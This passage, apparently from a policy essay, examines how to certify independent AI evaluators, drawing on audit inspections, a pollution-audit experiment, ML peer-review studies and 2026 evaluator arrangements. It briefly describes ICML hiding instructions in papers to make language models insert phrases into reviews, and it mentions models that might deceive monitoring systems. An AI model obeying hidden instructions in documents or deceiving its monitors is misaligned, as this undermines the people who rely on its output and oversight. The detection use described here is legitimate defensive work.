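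Inspection may improve audits even if clients never read the reports. Carcello and colleagues studied 4,719 clients of the four largest firms and found fewer signs of manipulated earnings after each of the first two inspections. DeFond and Lennox found that almost half of small audit firms left the market between 2002 and 2004, and that the firms that left did relatively poor work. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many other rules for companies and auditors in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from inspection.

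People also disagree about whether peer reviewers or PCAOB inspectors are better at the job. In 2010 the accounting scholar Mark DeFond, among others, described the reform as giving up expertise to gain independence. Peer reviewers were practising auditors with current knowledge, while PCAOB inspectors had left practice, though after an average of 12 years in it. Audit firms complain that inspectors misunderstand their work, but the firms with the worst reports complain most. Nobody seems to have tested whether inspectors' backgrounds affect their findings.

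Political opponents can also threaten an independent inspector. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, so the board survived. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC appointed a successor in January 2026. The board still inspects firms, but an AI certifier that depended on one government appointee could change just as quickly.

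Firms can prepare for independent inspections too. PCAOB inspectors announce their visits in advance, as peer reviewers did. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid a $50 million penalty in a case where staff had used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and had altered their files before the inspectors arrived.

### The Gujarat experiment

Both American systems left companies to choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed that arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change the way auditors measured pollution from factories.

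Every year, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, took air and water samples and reported to the regulator. The system had safeguards that many certification schemes lack. The regulator certified each team of auditors and renewed its certificate every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports.

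Nobody trusted the audit reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some samples and made up the missing numbers.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

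1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to back-check a random 20 percent of the readings. The engineers arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
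4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, dividing by the normal spread of readings for that pollutant, and averaging the results. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's readings will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but these errors tend to cancel in the average. An auditor who always reports too little pollution gets a clearly negative score.

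Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old system. The auditors of these factories did not know this might happen, and the results show how much they had hidden in their ordinary reports.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
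| Share of all readings falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for dust (particulate matter from boiler chimneys), but 59 percent of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. They still reported suspiciously many dust readings just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), so the reform did not end false reporting.

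Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, they still found that it reported more honestly at factories where an outsider paid and checked it than at factories that had hired it. If a certifier had asked colleagues whether such an auditor had integrity, they could not have given an accurate yes-or-no answer. A certificate based on an evaluator's character can therefore be misleading if her next client chooses her, pays her and can replace her.

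Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about 10 percent of the factories by cutting off their water or electricity. More honest reports about AI systems might change developers' behaviour much less if no authority acted on them.

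Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a bribe on top of the higher fee. They have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. An AI certifier that copied only the back-checks could not count on the same result.

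About 30 percent of the factories in each group filed no audit report in a given year. This could make the comparison of reports misleading if the missing factories differed between the groups, but adjusting for it changed the results little. A bigger problem is applying the results to AI, because a pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, while much of an AI evaluation consists of deciding what to test and how hard to try.

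### What each kind of check can detect

No study has compared colleagues' opinions, inspections and back-checks on the same auditors, but the way each one works suggests what it would find.

| Fault | Colleagues' opinions | Inspection of files | Back-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up results | Rarely, unless an insider talks | Only if the records look wrong | Yes, if the sample includes them |
| A badly chosen test | Often, if the method is public | Yes, if the inspectors are experts | No, if it repeats the same test |
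| Poor training or supervision | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the results suffer |
| Hidden ties to the client | Sometimes | Yes, if they appear in contracts or accounts | No |

The Gujarat engineers would have missed an auditor who honestly measured the wrong thing, because they measured the same thing. They could also have blamed an honest auditor when a factory ran its filters only on the day of the audit, since factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the engineers would come. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty only when it recurs at many factories.

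Back-checks are also better at catching repeated lies than single ones. If the engineers have a 20 percent chance of checking each visit, they have an 89 percent chance of checking at least one of ten invented results (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only a 20 percent chance of checking a single invented result. To deter that single lie, the penalty must be more than five times what the auditor gains by it. AI evaluators do a small number of large jobs, and one false report about a dangerous model could matter more than a hundred careless ones, so a certifier should check all of the most important evaluations and a sample of the rest.

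Repeating an AI test is more complicated than repeating a dust measurement. The developer has to keep the tested version of the model available and give the checker the same access the evaluator had. A model's answers also vary between runs, so the checker has to run the test many times before treating a different result as a sign that the first report was false.

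## The record of peer review in machine learning

Repeating every AI evaluation would be too expensive, so a certifier would depend on experts to read and judge their colleagues' work. Machine-learning researchers, whose field supplies many AI evaluators, already do this on a very large scale. They publish mainly at annual conferences, where at least three reviewers usually score each paper and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. Authors and reviewers normally don't learn each other's names, but the organisers know both. These reviews of researchers' work are therefore confidential, and careers depend on the results.

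### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which neither committee knew that another was judging the same papers.

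| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |

The committees disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance, a kappa of roughly 0.33. That is close to the figures for pairs of doctors reviewing case records, even though each committee had several reviewers and time for discussion.

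The committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If each average came from three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-reviewer reliability (r) of about 0.3, so reaching 0.70 would take six reviewers per paper. Cortes and Lawrence's own statistical model implies higher reliability. After removing each reviewer's general strictness, it attributes half of the remaining variation in scores to the paper and half to the reviewer's personal opinion. Averages of three such scores should have a correlation of 0.75, which is higher than the correlation in either year. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, which may make their scores more alike than independent opinions would be. A certifier should therefore record raters' scores before they talk to one another.

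Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When the 2021 organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs said in 48 percent of their answers that the paper could have gone either way, and conceded in only 7 percent that the other committee had been right. Sometimes, however, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

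Reviewers agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. A certificate given only to a few top AI evaluators would probably be more arbitrary than one with a moderate pass mark.

Cortes and Lawrence point out one advantage of disagreement among reviewers. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better that they make different ones, because consistent mistakes would always exclude the same kind of work. An evaluator with an unusual method might fail before one panel and pass before another, so a certifier should offer a second review by different people.

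Peer review has changed since both experiments. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025, and language models have changed how people write papers and reviews. Growth alone may not have made decisions less consistent, since submissions increased fivefold between the two experiments without any clear effect on consistency. No comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026 is well known. The conferences' recent reports are more about fraud, leaks and the use of AI.

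### Scores and later citations

Two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence tested the 2014 reviewers' judgments by counting each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, effectively zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

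Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. This would suit a certifier that mainly needs to reject poor evaluators, though a correlation of 0.22 is still weak. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores, which lowers a correlation even if the reviewers judge well.

Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper's results are correct, because researchers also cite papers that are fashionable or convenient. A certifier of AI evaluators could compare reviewers' scores with back-checks instead of citations.

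Reviewers also stated their confidence in their judgement, and among accepted papers that confidence predicted citations better than the score did (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, a certifier's reviewers might be more confident about a well-written safety report whether or not the tests behind it were good.

### Rings of friendly reviewers

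Before a conference assigns papers, reviewers "bid" by marking those they would like to review. In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), the computer scientist Michael Littman described how groups of authors abuse bidding. They tell one another the titles of their papers, conceal their connections, bid for each other's work and then praise it regardless of its quality. Hiding authors' names doesn't prevent this, because the colluders already know which papers are the group's.

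In 2020 Jecmen and colleagues proposed a defence that limits the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper. An algorithm matches papers to reviewers' expertise as closely as the limit allows, then assigns the papers by lottery. If the limit is 50 percent and the draws are independent, two friends who bid for each other's papers have at most a one-in-four chance of both succeeding.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) estimates that this method lowers assignment quality, a measure of how well reviewers suit their papers, by 5 to 15 percent. It is unclear how much worse this makes the reviews.

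The lottery would protect a small field much less. Suppose a type of AI testing has six qualified reviewers outside the candidate's organisation and each file needs three. The average reviewer then has a 50 percent chance of getting the file, so no algorithm can set the limit on each reviewer's chance any lower. With 60 qualified reviewers, the limit could be as low as 5 percent.

Collusion rings are hard to detect from their members' bids to review papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection algorithms on two realistic sets of bids. In one set, colluders could get assigned to up to 30 percent of the other members' papers without detection. Even when ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no algorithm produced a list of suspects that overlapped with the real ring by more than 31 percent. Colluders can also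 hide by bidding on many similar papers by people outside the ring.

Honest specialists may also bid for one another's papers because they work on the same problems. *CABAL* (2026), a simulation of bidding at a conference, concludes that such bidding does not prove collusion. It suggests checking whether the suspects end up reviewing each other unusually often and whether their scores differ from those of other reviewers. Even then, the evidence should only start an investigation.

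A certifier could avoid the problem with bids by not taking any. But if it used software to match raters to files, people could still manipulate the match. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* notes that a reviewer can do this by choosing which publications to list, and an author can do it by adding background sentences that resemble the reviewer's work.

Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. Organisers who had only a name and email address could not be sure who was reviewing. A certifier would have to verify its raters' identities, for example by contacting them through their employers.

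### The OpenReview leak

On 27 November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, a website that manages peer review, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs at many conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was in the middle of its discussion period, when authors reply to reviewers and reviewers may change their scores.

According to ICLR's timeline, its team heard about the bug at 10:09 a.m. US Eastern time, and OpenReview fixed it at 11:10. An hour later, the team learned that details of 10,000 ICLR submissions were already circulating. These were about 45 percent of the conference's papers, according to an ICLR statement quoted in the personal blog post *Another vivid example*. All public copies that ICLR knew of were offline by 1 December, but people who had downloaded the data could keep it.

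ICLR (2026) says in its retrospective that reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment began arriving immediately after the leak. It is unclear how many there were. *Another vivid example* describes people posting reviewers' names under their reviews, and a reviewer who had listed 40 weaknesses and 40 questions in every review but quickly raised a score after the leak. This second account is hearsay, but one would expect such behavior when a critic's chance of being identified rises from nearly zero to one.

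ICLR's organisers assigned new area chairs and restored the scores from before the discussion. This kept score changes made under intimidation from affecting decisions, but it also erased changes by reviewers whom the authors had honestly persuaded.

The same bug did much less harm where reviewing was almost over. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that nearly all reviews for its language-technology conferences were final before the leak, so it could have influenced only a few late ones. Its parent organisation, ACL, threatened anyone who used the leaked names with rejection and multi-year bans. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* and ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) also warned against harassment. Such penalties may deter public threats, but they can hardly stop an author from quietly refusing to hire a critic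 years later.

The leak could also help researchers measure how much reviewers' frankness depends on secrecy. The circulating data left out more than half of ICLR's papers, so researchers could compare how scores changed for exposed and unexposed papers before the organisers stepped in. No such comparison is well known.

A certifier could reduce the damage from a similar leak by storing names separately from ratings and deleting the link between them after the appeals period. But it would then lose the records it needs to detect two people exchanging favours over many years. Keeping those records offline would be a reasonable compromise.

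### Reviews written by AI

A reviewer can also have a language model write the review. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, had classified 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the company benefits from attention to the problem, but even half that share would be thousands of reviews.

AI assistance may also make reviews more lenient. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8 percent of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. These reviews tended to give higher scores, and a borderline paper that received one was more likely to be accepted.

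In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers that would make a language model put particular phrases into a review. This caught about 500 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and ICML rejected papers by these reviewers. It was a rare direct test of whether researchers in this field keep a promise when they think nobody is checking. There were probably more offenders, because the test could only catch people who gave the file to a model and copied its answer without noticing the phrases.

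If three raters paste in the same model's opinion, their agreement gives a certifier no more evidence than that one opinion would. Asking raters to explain their scores in a short conversation would make such copying harder.

AI can also improve reviews that people write. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a language model sent reviewers private suggestions about vague or mistaken comments, and 27 percent of those who received suggestions revised their reviews.

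### How far safety researchers agree

Conference papers cover all of machine learning, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied judgements of AI safety research in particular. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

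Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, with whom the researcher had not discussed the proposals. Overall agreement was 53 percent before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49 percent afterwards. When the researcher had strong confidence in the revised scores, agreement was 68 percent.

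The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77 percent of pairs. Because these were fairly clear cases, the figure is weak evidence of how often safety researchers agree in general.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23 percent of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. In another 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

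Reviewers of a finished AI evaluation could see what the evaluator did and found, so they might agree more often than these researchers did about plans. But the ten researchers came through only two organisations in the field, and a wider group might agree less often.

AI models did worse than people at predicting the researchers' preferences. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5's score rose to 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of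 about ten points.

Models do much better when the standard is a measured result instead of other people's preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems and measured how much computing time they needed to reach a given score. The models only designed and interpreted the experiments, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost. A certifier might therefore get more from AI by having it help repeat an evaluator's experiments than by asking it to rate the evaluator.

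### What a paper shows about honesty

A paper, like an evaluator's report, seldom shows what its authors left out. Reviewers struggle to agree even on visible ethical problems. In the 2021 experiment, one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of fewer than one, so the reviewers shared some judgement. The flags covered everything from privacy to plagiarism, and Beygelzimer and colleagues say reviewers were unsure what to flag.

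Checks of specific facts work better. The ICLR 2026 organisers searched papers for references to nonexistent works, which language models often invent. At least three people examined each paper with suspect references, and the organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, subject to appeal. Anyone can look up a reference, so no reviewer had to judge the author's character.

A certifier could similarly compare the number of tests in an evaluator's report with the number in the computer logs. This would catch an evaluator who ran ten tests and reported only the nine that had results favorable to the developer, even if every sentence of her report was true.

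## AI evaluators in 2026 and who vouches for them

Machine-learning conferences can draw on thousands of reviewers, but only a few small organisations test the most advanced AI models from outside the companies that build them. The best known is METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Transluce, also a non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire, an investor-backed company, studies their internal computations. SecureBio tests how much models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and accounting and cybersecurity firms sell audits of developers' procedures.

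The field appears to be small. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has twelve member organisations, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, selected 20 organisations for a workshop on evaluators in July 2026, and 19 took part. The selection criteria were experience of high-quality evaluations and "thought leadership" in AI governance, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Thought leadership is uncomfortably close to the kind of prominence that gets surgeons onto "best doctor" lists.

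Both lists omit evaluators that did not join or apply, but the field must still be far smaller than the British AI assurance market, where most companies have probably never tested a frontier model.

Evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Goodfire has investors, including Anthropic, which is a developer. Audit firms charge the companies they examine, as accountants do.

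### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will do similar work there.

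| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the developer can still do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

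These terms are much better than a few days of access to a finished model. Someone who can read internal messages and talk to engineers might notice results that the developer left out of its reports. But readers cannot tell whether a redacted line hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot make the examiner leave, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

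METR's presence at both companies lets it compare them, which few others can do. It also means that a blind spot in METR's methods could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers at once. If a certifier wanted to know how good METR's work inside Anthropic was, most of the people who had seen it up close would work for METR or Anthropic.

### What the White House accord asks for

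On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page White House accord. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) summarises the accord's four layers. Each company should run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

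The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Congress is at an impasse over legislation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text includes a statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

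*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which came from a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

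These deadlines fall in an odd order. The auditors start a month before the companies must have the standards that an auditor would normally check the controls against, and the companies write those standards themselves. The board committees may well meet before any auditor has reported.

The auditors' job is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different job. A cybersecurity firm with experience of auditing procedures could check whether staff followed up every alarm from a monitoring system, but it might not know whether the system would detect a model that was trying to deceive it.

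Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on accreditation would bring it business. The complaint is still right, and some of the remedies would burden audit firms, such as having to disclose commercial ties before the work starts and state what an audit left out. Desai also concedes that neither technical testers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

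Trump told reporters that the six companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord contains little mutual policing beyond regular meetings to agree on standards and best practices. That is probably for the best, since the companies, like the largest American audit firms, might go easy on one another to keep regulators out.

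### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the accord because it is binding. The law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. Annual audits make it harder for a developer to delay an audit until a convenient moment, but if developers choose their auditors, the prospect of repeat business gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

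The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control or help with building weapons. The accompanying *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it agree to use adequately qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early, for example with a public call, and found no one suitable.

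The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" unusually important. A low standard would let almost anyone do the evaluation, but if the standard is so high that only three organisations meet it and all three are busy, a developer can truthfully report that it found nobody. The regulator then gets no external evaluation, which may be worse than getting one from a slightly less experienced team. A sensible standard would account for how many evaluators could meet it that year.

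### The Forum's letter and the AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have proposed terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It appeared after the heads of several developers had called for embedding outside evaluators, and it sets out five conditions:

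1. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Developers should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Developers may redact reports only for a limited time and for a few purposes, such as security and privacy, and must allow direct contact with the board.
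4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as a developer's own highly privileged employees.

The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI partly meet these conditions. OpenAI uses several evaluators, for example, and Anthropic gives METR staff broad access.

Many signatories work for organisations that might get the embedded jobs, so they are asking for good terms for themselves. Most of the conditions would still make their reports more believable, and the first would stop evaluators from taking some profitable work.

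The first condition forbids pay that depends on the findings, but it allows the developer to pay an ordinary fee. Gujarat's factory auditors received ordinary fees and were still dishonest when factories could replace them. The fourth condition partly covers this, but a developer can quietly decline to renew a contract without calling it retaliation.

The letter also has very little on competence. It asks for "deep relevant technical expertise" but does not suggest who should judge whether an evaluator has it.

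The letter recommends the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that others could codify and enforce. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It bars developers from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report. METR used the standard for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, and Transluce and SecureBio are also early adopters.

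A checklist lets readers compare evaluations, which the usual private contract does not. But the evaluator fills it in, so its usefulness depends on the evaluator's honesty and on whether it includes the right questions.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that these organisations are independent. Bak-Coleman traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators, while staff move between all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and later worked for a charitable grant-maker. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was previously its chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. Dattani also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sets a standard for AI agents and so vouches for AI itself.

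Bak-Coleman made the chart of these connections with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes, so individual links need checking. There is little doubt about the general pattern, because many of the careers involved are described on the organisations' own websites.

The effect of the shared funding on results is harder to determine. A donor who owns shares in a developer may prefer mild reports, while one who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming ones, and some donors probably do both. Bak-Coleman compares this funding to tobacco and pharmaceutical companies paying for research. There is good evidence that company-sponsored medical studies reach favourable conclusions more often, but the sponsor of those studies usually sells the drug, whereas an evaluator's donors are at least one step removed from the company selling the product. A better test would be to have evaluators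 with different funders examine the same model and see whether their conclusions differed in a consistent direction.

People involved in the Forum responded to this first essay by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then read AEF-1 and listed its loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

The most important one concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or have an offer to start one next month. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

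Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, before the company's planned sale of shares to the public, included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
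- A researcher left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The move does not appear in that report's checklist.

The first case is the most worrying because the evaluator stood to gain from Anthropic's good opinion during the work. But Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. If the account is accurate, METR did tell readers about the talks, and the "No" was a truthful answer to a question that was too narrow. The disclosure helps, but readers still have to guess how much the talks mattered.

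The other two cases are weaker. A former employee may feel loyal to OpenAI, may have left because she disliked how it worked, or may know where to look for problems. People with experience of frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them, so banning anyone with recent ties would exclude some of the most competent evaluators. PNAS asks authors to disclose such ties and does not ban those who have them. AEF-1 could do the same by adding a question about the past four years and another about job offers.

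Limiting the role of someone with a conflict of interest is an option between disclosure and a ban. Two American heart associations let guideline panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. A team of evaluators could similarly let a member who is discussing a job with a developer explain that developer's systems to colleagues, but have others draw the conclusions.

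To test for conflicts of interest, METR staff write down the full details of any conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is broader than AEF-1's checklist and would cover a job offer, a sister's shares or an old friendship. Its weakness is that METR imagines how an outsider would react instead of asking one.

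Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, or vice versa. The nearest real case is Goodfire, which took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

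Any bias here would probably make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, which is less dangerous for the public than being too lenient. Competitors were among the toughest reviewers when American audit firms checked one another. OpenAI may worry more that a company partly owned by a rival will see its confidential work.

Some of the remaining gaps concern people who are not on the evaluation team. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money for his new organisation from their father's charity and then accepts a job from the sister's company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. AEF-1's general rule on disclosing conflicts might, but only if the evaluator recognised these ties as conflicts and admitted them.

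The last gap is that nearly every evaluator wants access to the next model, and the developer decides who gets it. A disclosure rule cannot fix this, because nearly all evaluators would disclose the same conflict. The pressure to please the developer would go away only if someone else chose the evaluator.

### Ways to qualify an evaluator

Regulators, researchers and businesses have suggested several ways of deciding who is fit to do this work.

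The EU's AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It asked for experts' views in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) in June, presented a proposal at the July workshop and published its report in October. Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, know how to run tests and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission describes the reaction as positive overall, with some questions and concerns, and says the AI Office may still change its views as the field develops.

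Financial independence is a matter of degree, so scores suit it well. Suppose two evaluators each earn $500,000 a year from the same developer. A yes-or-no question about payment would treat them alike, even if that money is 5 percent of one's $10 million income and 83 percent of the other's $600,000 income. Losing it would be a nuisance for the first but would probably force the second to close.

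The Office should not add the two kinds of score together, however. An evaluator with 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence would get the same total as one with 6 for each, although the first may be controlled by a developer. A separate minimum for each score would prevent that. The workshop's participants, who were experienced evaluation organisations, also suggested changes to the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. They know the subject best, but some of them will presumably want good scores.

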